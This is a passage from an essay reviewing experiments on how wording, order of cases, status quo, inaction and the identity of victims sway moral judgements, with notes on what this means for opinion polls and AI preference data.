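The corrected figure is less certain than its narrow confidence interval (0.16 to 0.28) suggests. Trim-and-fill attributes any lopsidedness to missing studies, but small experiments may have had stronger effects for other reasons, such as their choice of scenario, and the method performs poorly when true effects vary as much as these do. It also assumes that the weakest results went missing, whereas the cluster at the significance threshold suggests that journals accepted results because they were significant or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they were. The true average could be higher or lower than 0.22. The effect for the disease problem is probably much larger, because a large survey of academics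 found an effect close to the original one.

### "Kill", "save" and the order of the cases

The clearest test outside the disease problem involves no gamble. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half of the participants read versions worded in terms of killing and half read versions worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced the answers, and people were more willing to act when they read the "saving" version. Trolley cases don't offer a choice between a sure outcome and a risky one, so the curve of prospect theory can't fully explain the effect. Part of it may arise because "kill" brings to mind a rule that "save" does not.

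Petrinovich and O'Neill then kept the wording fixed and varied the order of the dilemmas. Order affected people's answers in a series made up of one kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that the effects of wording and order "were not always large nor did they always appear".

Later studies found that the order of presentation affects verdicts on some cases more than others. In an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, which Demaree-Cotton tabulates, 94 per cent of people accepted diverting the trolley with a lever when they saw that case first, but only 78 per cent did so after considering pushing a man off a footbridge. Acceptance of pushing was similar in both orders, at 46 and 48 per cent. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, suggest that a principle brought to mind by one case may carry over to the next. A person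 who has just refused to push a man to his death may think that pulling the lever is also killing one to save five, and hesitate. In their own experiment, the share who said the lever should not be pulled rose from 32 to 68 per cent when the series began with the least acceptable case instead of the most acceptable. Each group had only 25 people, however, so that estimate is imprecise.

Even when an order effect is not an error, it creates a practical problem for a survey with several moral questions. The designer can shuffle the questions for each respondent so that no single order pushes every answer the same way, but the average then mixes answers from people who had different comparisons in mind.

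### Do professional philosophers resist?

Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* recounts that some philosophers objected to these findings because the early experiments tested almost only laypeople, so the results might not apply to people with training. This objection became known as the expertise defence. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested it.

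In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants judged three kinds of cases: trolley cases, pairs contrasting doing harm with allowing it, and pairs in which the same careless act turns out harmless or fatal. The order of the cases affected all three groups' judgements about equally. Among the philosophers, 54 per cent rated pulling the lever and pushing the man as morally equal when the lever came first, and 73 per cent when the push came first. For philosophers with doctorates and a competence in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 per cent.

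The order of the cases even seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. After seeing the cases in one order, 62 per cent of the philosophers endorsed this doctrine, compared with 46 per cent after the other order. The pair did not replicate this result in their next study, where the figures were 59 and 62 per cent.

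That study was much larger and included the wording of the disease problem. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read about a disease or a nuclear accident and chose between a certain rescue and a gamble. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the options were worded as deaths and 32 per cent when they were worded as lives saved. Among the others, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. These differences convert to a *d* of about 1.1 for the philosophers and 1.0 for the others.

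Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about "different ways of describing the case", then made them pause for 15 seconds. These participants took nearly twice as long to answer as the others, but the wording affected them just as much. The 62 per cent of philosophers who already knew about framing effects, and the 13 per cent who claimed expertise on the subject, were not detectably less affected either. The samples of self-declared experts were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say the results surprised them, and they still doubt that the leading experts on trolley cases would change their verdicts with the order of the cases.

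Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts, who might also be expected to resist framing effects, were more likely than college students to follow the wording of the disease problem. These findings give little support to developers who hope that better-educated raters will avoid such effects. But when people who know about the effect still follow the wording, it raises the question of whether they are making a mistake.

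### Whether the two wordings mean the same thing

A and C are the same programme only if their numbers are exact. The psychologist David Mandel pointed out in 2014 that people often use a number to mean "at least" that many. Someone who says that a hall has 200 seats for a talk is not lying if it has 210. If people read A as saving at least 200 and C as killing at least 400, then C saves at most 200, while the gamble saves 200 on average. It would then be sensible to choose A over the gamble and the gamble over C. Only the certain programmes have this ambiguity, because their descriptions leave out what happens to everyone else, and in Parkinson and Byrne's study only the ratings of the certain programmes changed reliably.

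Mandel asked 147 people how they had read the numbers in a similar problem about a war-torn region. Sixty-four per cent had taken them to mean "at least" and 30 per cent "exactly". The usual framing effect appeared in the "at least" group but not in the "exactly" group. In another experiment, with 228 people, the effect depended on whether the text said "at least" or "exactly".

This evidence has limits. Thirty per cent of 147 is about 44 people, or about 22 for each wording. Groups that small would almost certainly be enough to detect an effect as large as Tversky and Kahneman's, but would miss one of *d* = 0.5 about two times in three. People may also have decided what the number meant after choosing, to make sense of their choice. Psychologists who check published findings on the blog Data Colada repeated the test with "exactly" and still found a framing effect.

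Schwitzgebel and Cushman add two arguments from their own data against the idea that ambiguous numbers explain the effect. Philosophers familiar with the problem presumably knew that the numbers were exact, yet the wording affected their answers as much as other people's. And people who had just answered a problem with the opposite wording split more evenly on the next one, although its numbers were just as ambiguous. The second argument is weaker than it looks, since some people may have noticed the change in wording and tried to be consistent.

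Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows the same attitudes to gains and losses in a case where people are unlikely to have read the numbers loosely. Participants made two choices about money. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a one-in-four chance of $1,000, and most took a three-in-four chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Of 150 people, 73 per cent chose this combination and 3 per cent chose the opposite one. The popular pair combines to give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is $10 better whether people win or lose. When another 86 people saw the combined outcomes, all of them chose the better pair. Caution over gains and risk-taking over losses can therefore lead people to choices they would reject if they saw the combined outcomes, though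 this result is for money, not lives.

A broader version of the objection can be made even if the numbers are exact. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two descriptions with the same literal content can still give a listener different information, because the speaker chose one of them. They call descriptions "information equivalent" only if a listener can draw no relevant conclusion from that choice, and hold that a framing effect is irrational only when the descriptions are equivalent in this sense. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of minced beef. A label reading "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean than this, while "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who prefers the first has made a reasonable inference. Likewise, a health official who says that a programme "will save 200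 people" may seem to be recommending it.

*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes an error, which breaks a rule of rationality, from a mistake, which leaves someone worse off in the conditions they normally live in. It argues that an error in a contrived experiment does not show that people will do badly outside it. Listening for hints in other people's wording, for example, may be a good habit overall.

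McDonald and colleagues reply that one would have to make this case separately for each scenario, and that wordings which really are equivalent would still expose unreliable judgements. Even if a respondent who takes a hint from the wording is behaving reasonably, their answer is still a poor measure of what they value, whether it goes into an opinion poll or an AI company's preference data. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so the hint carries no information. In a poll, the hint reflects what the pollster seems to think, and a respondent who takes it partly reports the pollster's view, which is close to deferring to authority.

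Most changes of wording in public debate also change the literal meaning. Kühberger distinguishes equivalent descriptions from emphasis framing, in which each description brings up different considerations. In a count of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007, about 60 per cent studied emphasis and about 20 per cent equivalent descriptions. Emphasis framing can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a problem of government spending. Someone who changes their mind after hearing about the cost may have learned something, and the disease problem gives no reason to call that a bias.

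### How many judgements change

Demaree-Cotton argues that framing effects are too small to discredit most intuitions. She estimates the share of people unaffected by framing by subtracting the size of the effect from 100 per cent. In the experiment with the dishonest car seller, for example, the order of the cases changed the result by 22 percentage points, so she infers that 78 per cent of people would have answered the same in either order. Across the 30 significant effects in her table, this share averages 80 per cent and is below 70 per cent for only four. An error rate of about 20 per cent is well below the 45 per cent in Sinnott-Armstrong's example, so she concludes that he has not made his case.

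She also thinks the experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes and on matters that affect people personally, whereas trolley cases are strange and designed to be hard.

But her figure has little to do with lives saved and lives lost. She leaves out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiments because their questions were about what people would choose, not what was morally right. The studies she keeps are mostly about order effects, plus a few that changed the agent from "Jim" to "you". Her subtraction gives much lower figures for the disease problem, with 50 per cent unmoved in the original experiment and 53 per cent among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers. The averages from the meta-analysis are closer to her claim. On an evenly divided question, a *d* of 0.50 leaves about 78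 per cent unmoved and a *d* of 0.22 about 90 per cent.

McDonald and colleagues object that her review missed many published studies and that the subtraction itself is unsound, because switches in opposite directions cancel out when two groups are compared. Suppose 60 per cent approve of an act under one wording and 40 per cent under another. The change in wording could have switched the verdicts of 20 per cent of people, all in the same direction, or of 40 per cent, with 30 per cent switching one way and 10 per cent the other. In principle, everyone could have switched. The subtraction gives only the largest share of people whose verdicts could have stayed the same, and just 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis gave both versions to the same people.

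Demaree-Cotton also acknowledges that an average effect of 20 per cent could mean that the wording sways everyone a fifth of the time, or that it always sways a fifth of people. She suspects that the truth is in between. She also worries about several influences acting at once. If each left 80 per cent of judgements unchanged and they acted independently, two would leave 64 per cent unchanged and three about 51 per cent. She knew of no experiment that had tested how they combine.

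The two sides disagree about how much error is acceptable, as well as about how much framing changes moral judgements. The philosopher Joshua May holds that it changes only a minority of them, and only slightly. In an earlier exchange with him, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argued in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that the effects would cause trouble even if his estimates were right. The 2021 paper gives a reason: moral mistakes can break up families and friendships, so even a fairly low rate of error may be too high. Pollsters have a different standard, because even a small shift can reverse a close majority, and people tend to commission polls on questions that divide opinion.

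### A contrast with disgust

Some of the irrelevant influences that psychologists have reported do not hold up under this kind of scrutiny. For years, one of the best-known claims in moral psychology was that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when something unrelated disgusts them, such as a bad smell in the room. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 studies, including unpublished ones, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.11, equivalent to a shift from about 47 to 53 per cent on an evenly split question. After a correction for publication bias, the effect was −0.01. Landy and Goodwin regard even the uncorrected figure as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had flaws that could have produced a difference even if disgust had no effect.

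After correction, the wording effect was a little under half its original size, and it appeared again at nearly full strength among more than a thousand academics. Anyone collecting moral judgements therefore has much better reason to test two wordings of a question than to worry about how the room smells.

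## Experiments that change the starting point: status quo and inaction

A single word in the disease problem sets the point from which people count gains and losses, but in most real decisions existing arrangements set it, such as a country's tax rate or a hospital's waiting list. Every proposal would therefore change something already in place. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published the first controlled experiments on whether people favour an option because it is already in place.

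### The option already in place

One of their questions was about how a national commission should split a fixed road safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. In the neutral version, people chose among four splits, such as 70 per cent for cars and 30 per cent for highways. The other versions presented one of the four as the current split, worded that option as "maintain present budget amounts", and described the rest as increases and decreases.

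Each split therefore appeared in three roles: as the existing policy, as an alternative to it, and as one of four options with no history. If history doesn't matter, a split should be equally popular in all three. Across six questions of this kind, 17 of the 24 options were most popular as the existing arrangement, less popular in the neutral version and least popular as an alternative. The difference in popularity between the existing and alternative roles was statistically significant for 14.

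The original study used small groups, and Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, estimated that it had on average only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They registered their plans in advance and repeated four of the questions with 311 and then 316 Americans recruited online. Answers to three of the four showed the bias: the safety budget, a choice of investments for an inheritance and a choice between college jobs.

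The safety budget gave the strongest result. Presenting a split as the existing policy instead of as an alternative multiplied the odds that people would choose it by at least 2.5 in the first experiment and 2.8 in the second. These figures convert to a *d* of about 0.5 or a little more, close to the uncorrected average for wording effects. Every split was also more popular when presented as the existing policy than in the neutral version, though two of those eight differences could have been due to chance.

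The fourth question asked people to choose the colour of a car they had ordered, after the dealer had called to offer one in a particular colour. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found a bias for every colour, but the replication found little or none. Xiao and colleagues suggest that most people know which colours they like, whereas few have a settled view about highway budgets. That fits Slovic's account, in which people construct preferences while answering. Another possible explanation is that switching colours costs nothing and carries no risk. The experiments did not test which explanation is right.

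The versions also word the options differently. If cars already get 70 per cent of the money, each alternative is described as a decrease in the car programme, while the neutral version just lists the shares. Part of the effect may therefore come from describing the alternatives as losses. This doesn't make the effect unreal, because loss aversion is a leading explanation of status quo bias, but the experiment can't separate a preference for what exists from a dislike of cuts.

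Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) found the same pattern outside the laboratory when they surveyed two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the service they already had. Bostrom and Ord (2006) give the results in *The Reversal Test*.

| | Chose their existing service | Chose the other group's service |
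|---|---|---|
| Customers with a reliable supply | 60.2 per cent | 5.7 per cent |
| Customers with an unreliable supply | 58.3 per cent | 5.8 per cent |

These households were not randomly assigned to their supply, so the two groups may have already differed. They also had time to adapt. A family used to power cuts may own a generator, and one with a steady supply may run a business from home. Still, such differences seem unlikely to explain why nearly 60 per cent of each group thought their own service was the best of six.

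### From private choices to moral verdicts

Most of this evidence is about what people would choose for themselves, where preferring what one already has can be sensible. In another well-known experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate and then let them swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become attached to their gifts, in which case keeping them was no mistake.

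Attachment to the status quo is a weaker justification for a moral judgement than for a consumer choice. Someone judging whether a policy is good for a whole population has to weigh everyone's attachments, not just their own, including those of people who would prefer the alternative. So if status quo bias affects moral judgements, it is easier to call it an error there than in consumer choices. But the experiments with mugs and electricity don't show that it does, because people may reason differently when they judge for others.

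The safety budget is the closest of these cases to a moral question, since it concerns public money and other people's lives. Even there, participants said what they would choose, not what they thought was right. Some may also have assumed that the commission had good reasons for its current split. Xiao and colleagues raise this possibility because an existing public policy has presumably survived other people's scrutiny. Treating the status quo as evidence in this way may be reasonable, but the answer then reflects both the respondent's values and their beliefs about what the commission knows.

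It can be hard to tell whether a single choice reflects a bias or a value. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small German town that had to move to make way for a mine. The authorities offered the townspeople several plans for a new town, at public expense, and they chose one much like the old town, whose layout had developed over centuries. Xiao and colleagues count this as status quo bias because the old layout was unlikely to be efficient. But the townspeople may have valued living in a place they recognised. In that case, planners who overruled their choice to correct a bias would have overridden something the townspeople cared about.

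### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for telling a reasoned defence of the status quo from a biased one. Their example is a safe and affordable genetic treatment that would raise human intelligence. Many people think its long-term consequences would be bad overall, perhaps because cleverer people would get bored more easily or invent more dangerous weapons.

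1. Someone judges that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it, by some equally safe method, would have good consequences.
3. If the person says that this would be bad too, they are committed to the view that the present level is better than those on either side of it.
4. Ask why. If they have no good answer, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

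The third step is the important one. Let *V*(*x*) be how good the consequences are when average intelligence is at level *x*, and let *x*₀ be the present level. The person claims that *x*₀ is at a peak, meaning that *V*(*x*₀) is greater than both *V*(*x*₀ + *e*) and *V*(*x*₀ − *e*) for some modest change *e*. But a curve usually has few peaks and many points on slopes, where a small step in one direction is an improvement. It would be a coincidence if human intelligence had stopped at a peak, so anyone who thinks it did should explain why. The argument is weaker for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak.

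Failing the test shifts the burden of proof to the person who failed it, but doesn't prove that they are biased or that the change would be good. Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to meet that burden.

The first is evolution. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably near its best value, because natural selection would have removed worse ones. Bostrom and Ord think this argument works poorly for intelligence. Larger brains had drawbacks in the past because food was scarce and large heads made birth dangerous, but both constraints are now less severe. Evolution also favours traits that help people reproduce, and these often aren't the traits that make their lives go well.

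Transition costs are another good reason to leave things alone. The metric system may be better than American units, but switching might cost more than it is worth. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would require new doors, cars and clothes. Someone who opposes both this and making everyone four inches shorter easily passes the test. Bostrom and Ord answer that if intelligence were raised, schools would pay for a new curriculum once, while the benefits would last.

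Risk can justify caution too, but only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. Bostrom and Ord argue that people find the dangers of enhancement easier to picture than its benefits, and that greater intelligence might reduce other risks, such as pandemics. They also consider the view that we have duties only to people who will exist whatever we decide, so creating cleverer people benefits nobody. They reply that existing people could gain by becoming cleverer themselves, or from the inventions of a more capable younger generation.

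The treatment might be unfair if only the rich could afford it. The reversed question is then whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage, and hardly anyone will say yes. Bostrom and Ord concede that this argument has a gap when a person's welfare is exactly average. A change in either direction would then make society less equal, so the person's present level really is the best one for equality.

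Some opponents of enhancement do not need any of these defences. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that genetic selection gives parents too much control over what their children are like, and he seems to think that they already have too much. He would welcome a change in the opposite direction, so his view passes the reversal test. By contrast, the US President's Council on Bioethics expressed doubts about much longer lives, said that it would not want shorter ones, and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord think that the council should have explained how these positions fit together.

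Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test needs modifying, that Bostrom and Ord leave the burden of proof unclear, and that they overlook one way of meeting it. He also thinks the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. The test has little force in at least one large class of cases, those where people have deliberately set the present value at a peak, because the argument from coincidence assumes that nobody did. For example, doctors arrive at a standard dose of a drug by trying higher and lower ones, so a patient who objects to both more and less of it is probably right. Bostrom and Ord observe that their test seems less persuasive in economic policy than in human enhancement, and suggest that people are less biased about matters they have more experience of. Another explanation is that governments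 have adjusted tax rates many times but have never adjusted human intelligence.

A deeper objection is that people may value what exists because it exists. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that it can be reasonable to want to preserve existing things of value even when something slightly better could replace them. Someone might refuse to exchange an old friend for a slightly kinder one. If Nebel is right, a person can favour the status quo for none of Bostrom and Ord's reasons and still not be making a mistake. But the defence works best for particular people, places and traditions, and it is harder to see why an average level of intelligence or a budget split should deserve loyalty.

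The reversal test is attractive for value elicitation because it needs only one extra question. A pollster who asks whether a speed limit should go up can also ask whether it should go down. But the same people must answer both questions, because a majority can oppose each change even when few people oppose both. Suppose 45 per cent of the public want a higher limit, 45 per cent want a lower one and 10 per cent are content with the current one. Then 55 per cent oppose raising it and 55 per cent oppose lowering it, so the public as a whole fails the test although 90 per cent want a change. Majorities against both changes are evidence of bias only if many individuals oppose both and can't say why.

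### Reversing twice

People can easily pass the first test by citing transition costs or risk, and it is hard to judge whether these are large enough to outweigh the benefits of a change. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised a second test that includes both in the example.

1. A chemical that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors can offset it exactly with a gene therapy that raises intelligence permanently. Most people would say that they should.
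2. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so if nobody does anything, people will become cleverer than they ever were.
3. Ask whether anyone should prevent this, for example by pouring more poison into the water. Almost everyone finds that absurd.
4. But leaving the water alone produces the same result as enhancing a population that nobody had ever poisoned. If the first outcome is good, there is a strong case that the second is good too.

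The argument relies on two meanings of "status quo". It can mean the present level of intelligence, which the therapy protects in the first step, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which in the second step is a rise in intelligence. People who favour the status quo in both senses end up accepting enhancement. They can't easily appeal to costs and risks again, since they would have considered those when they decided to let intelligence rise.

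The test is ingenious, but people may reject poisoning the water supply because it is a harmful act, whatever they think about the level of intelligence that follows. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that acting and allowing might differ morally and limit their conclusion to consequences, but that difference may still influence readers' intuitions. Someone who thought that greater intelligence would be slightly bad for the world might still refuse to damage people's brains to prevent it. The double reversal test removes a possible bias towards the status quo, but it relies on a judgement that is especially open to a bias towards inaction.

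### The experience machine

Philosophers have applied the reversal idea in experiments on an argument about well-being. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in. Many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain affect how well a person's life goes. They reasoned that people should plug in if pleasure is all that matters, so their refusal means that contact with reality must matter too.

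Most people refuse to connect to Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original story to 79 students, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. But the students already lived in reality, or assumed they did, so they may have refused only because they didn't want their lives to change.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in a study published in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and then to say whether they wanted to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent did when the story did not describe their real life, 13 per cent when their real life was as an inmate of a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when it was as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value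 the life they are used to, whether or not it is real.

Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, explicitly treats such a reversal as an application of Bostrom and Ord's test. If people refused the machine only because they valued reality, about 84 per cent should also have chosen reality from inside it. If they cared only about the status quo, almost everyone should have stayed plugged in. The answers fall between these predictions. Taken at face value, 54 per cent would choose reality from either starting point, 16 per cent would choose the machine from either, and 30 per cent would stay where they started. On this reading, status quo bias is substantial, but most people still value reality.

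De Brigard's numbers support only tentative conclusions. He had 24 students in each condition, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and he did not test Nozick's original story on the same population. His reversal also changed more than the starting point. People who leave the machine lose everyone they have ever known, which is a good reason to stay even for someone who cares deeply about reality. The philosopher Basil Smith criticised the study on this ground in 2011.

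Later experiments suggest that relationships matter a lot. *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of slides from 2018 by Weijers, describes offering a machine to 140 Americans online, of whom 58 per cent refused. When another 101 people read that all their family and friends had already decided to enter their own machines, only 32 per cent refused. Much of what looks like attachment to reality, or to the status quo, may therefore be attachment to particular people. The drop from 84 to 58 per cent between two fairly similar offers also shows how much the answers depend on the details of the story and on who reads it.

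In a 2014 study, Weijers tried to remove the starting point altogether. Seventy-seven students read about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and now had to choose one for good. Neither option was his status quo. About 55 per cent said that the machine would be best for him. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than with Nozick's story, but Weijers attributes only 12 of those points to balancing Boris's past. He attributes another 12 to having students judge for a stranger, which was also meant to weaken the pull of the familiar, and 16 to removing other distractions. Such distractions are common. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's offer ignored some condition of the story, for example by worrying that the machine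 might break down.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris's life in the machine had been far more enjoyable. A person can think that reality is good for us and still recommend the machine because the extra pleasure outweighs that good. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people (90 per cent) said that Boris should choose the real one.

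| Situation | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer (Weijers) | 79 | 84 per cent |
| Already plugged in, real life not described (De Brigard) | 24 | 54 per cent |
| Already plugged in, really in prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 13 per cent |
| Already plugged in, really rich in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50 per cent |
| Stranger with half a life in each, machine more pleasant (Weijers) | 77 | 45 per cent |
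| The same stranger, both lives equally happy (Rowland) | 81 | 90 per cent |
| Newer version of the offer (Weijers) | 140 | 58 per cent |
| Newer version, family and friends also in machines (Weijers) | 101 | 32 per cent |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Rowland's result severely undermined because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. Rowland anticipated this objection and had asked participants to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 indicated that the choice made no difference. A more serious problem is that choosing the real life in his version means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who is nearly sure that only pleasure matters should choose it in case reality matters too. His experiment is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

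This series of experiments is a useful model for anyone who suspects status quo bias in a set of moral judgements. Reversing the starting point changed people's answers, so the 84 per cent figure doesn't measure how many people value reality. But no single reversal measured the bias alone, because changing the starting point also changed the friendships and pleasures that came with it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion to the possible influences on people's answers.

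### Doing nothing

Keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing, so studies often mix up the two. They differ when things will change unless someone acts. If a law is about to expire, for example, a member of parliament who prefers inaction will let it lapse, while one who prefers the status quo will vote to renew it. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron used decisions of this kind in 1992 and found that people tended to prefer inaction even when it led to change. As Bostrom and Ord mention, this preference for inaction, called omission bias, may therefore explain some findings that researchers had attributed to status quo bias. Xiao and colleagues cite other evidence that the two biases can operate independently.

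The standard experiment on omission bias comes from Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991). John is due to play tennis against a stronger opponent who is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. John hopes his opponent will eat the dressing and fall ill. In one version, John recommends it. In the other, the opponent orders it before John can speak, and John says nothing. John's aim and the outcome are the same in both versions, but people tend to judge him more harshly when he recommends the dressing.

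In *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios* (2020), Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated this experiment with 313 people, giving each version to a different group. Participants rated John's behaviour as more immoral when he spoke than when he stayed silent, with a *d* of about 0.45. They also thought that he caused the harm to a greater degree and intended it more, although both versions gave him the same intention. In everyday life, it is usually reasonable to infer stronger intent from speaking than from silence, since a person who stays silent may be distracted or unsure. Some of the extra blame may come from participants making that inference in a story where it doesn't hold.

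Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 21 samples in a 2022 meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. The average effect was *g* = 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. On an evenly divided question, 0.45 is the difference between 40 and 60 per cent. The interval runs from 47 against 53 per cent, which would matter only in a close vote, to 33 against 67. The average is about as large as the uncorrected one for wording, but much less certain, because it rests on far fewer experiments. The effect was stronger when people assigned blame than when they decided what to do. (Some AI models show a stronger bias towards inaction than people do.)

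This is a bias only if the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter, and about half of each group in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study thought it does. In 2006 Cushman, Young and Hauser asked people to justify their verdicts on pairs of cases. Most of those who judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission could give that difference as their reason. Far fewer could explain why they treated harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. So many people can state and defend the act-omission distinction, which sets it apart from the influence of the words "kill" and "save".

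They also have respectable arguments for the distinction. Anyone can meet a duty not to harm others at any time, while a duty to prevent all harm would take over a person's life. Someone who pushes one man in front of a trolley to save five also uses him for other people's benefit without his consent. Opponents reply that the victims of inaction die too, and that the distinction is a poor excuse for officials whose job is to prevent those deaths.

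These arguments are strongest for judgements of blame, where the measured effect is larger, and much weaker when the same person bears the risks of both acting and not acting. In 1990 Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine an illness that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but might itself kill some. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed clearly fewer than 10. Each child faces either the risk from the illness or the risk from the vaccine, so vaccinating does not sacrifice one child for another. A parent who refuses a vaccine that would kill 5 in 10,000 doubles the child's chance of dying, and a principle against using people as means does not justify that refusal.

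## Experiments that change who is affected: race and group membership

Many decisions, unlike vaccination, help some people at the expense of others, and judgements may depend on who those people are. Researchers test for this with an identity swap, in which they change only a name, a photograph or a nationality in a dilemma and give each version to a different group of participants.

Few experiments change the race or group membership of the people affected. Hester and Gray's *The Moral Psychology of Raceless Genderless Strangers* reviewed 48 articles on whether people judge harm differently when it is a means to an end rather than a side effect. Only one of them had examined the identity of the people in the scenarios.

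### Chip Ellsworth and Tyrone Payton

The best-known identity swaps come from *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009). The researchers first asked 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, which facts about a victim should count when deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good.

| Fact about the victim | Should not count | Should count |
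|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 92 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Race | 87 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Nationality | 87 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Gender | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Health | 51 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Closeness to the respondent | 46 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Age | 38 per cent | 62 per cent |

Students' politics made no reliable difference to any of these answers. A verdict that shifts with race or nationality would therefore conflict with a premise that most liberals and most conservatives accept.

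In the first experiment, 88 students read about a runaway trolley heading for 100 people trapped in a bus. Someone stops it by throwing a large man onto the track. For half of the students, the man was named Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was named Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The text never mentioned race, but the researchers expected readers to infer it. The students rated how justified and how moral the act was. They also rated general principles, such as that we should never kill innocent people even if the result would be better. The researchers combined these ratings into one score for consequentialism, here meaning a willingness to sacrifice one person for many.

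Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone. For students one standard deviation to the left of the sample's average, the published statistics convert to a *d* of roughly 1, though the estimate is imprecise with only 88 people. Students equally far to the right gave the two men almost identical scores. The sample leaned left, so many of these "conservatives" may have been moderates.

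That experiment changed the people saved as well as the person killed. The second changed only the victim, a dying man whom someone considers throwing off an overcrowded lifeboat. Among 176 students and members of the public, liberals again found it more acceptable to sacrifice Chip (*d* ≈ 0.5), and conservatives again showed no reliable difference. When asked whether they would have answered differently about a man of another race, 92 per cent of the members of the public said no.

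The names are an imperfect signal of race. Only 64 per cent of those asked guessed that Tyrone was black, and 79 per cent guessed that Chip was white. "Ellsworth III" also suggests inherited money, so some of the liberals may have been reacting to class.

Uhlmann and colleagues think liberals' strong dislike of anti-black prejudice, rather than loyalty to their own group, made sacrificing a black man seem worse to them. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, 2026) traces moral disagreement to different assumptions about who is vulnerable. On that account, liberals might instead be applying a single principle to different beliefs about how vulnerable each person is. But this explanation fits the lifeboat scenario poorly, since either man would soon have died of his injuries.

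### Iraqi and American civilians

Uhlmann and colleagues then chose a swap they expected to affect conservatives. Early in the Iraq War, 144 students in California read about military leaders who ordered an attack to protect their own side's fighters, knowing it might kill civilians. In one version, an American attack killed Iraqi civilians; in the other, an attack by Iraqi insurgents killed American civilians. Conservatives accepted the deaths more readily when the victims were Iraqi (*d* ≈ 0.6). Liberals leaned slightly the other way, but not reliably. Because the attackers changed along with the victims, conservatives may have been judging which side had the better cause rather than whose lives counted for more.

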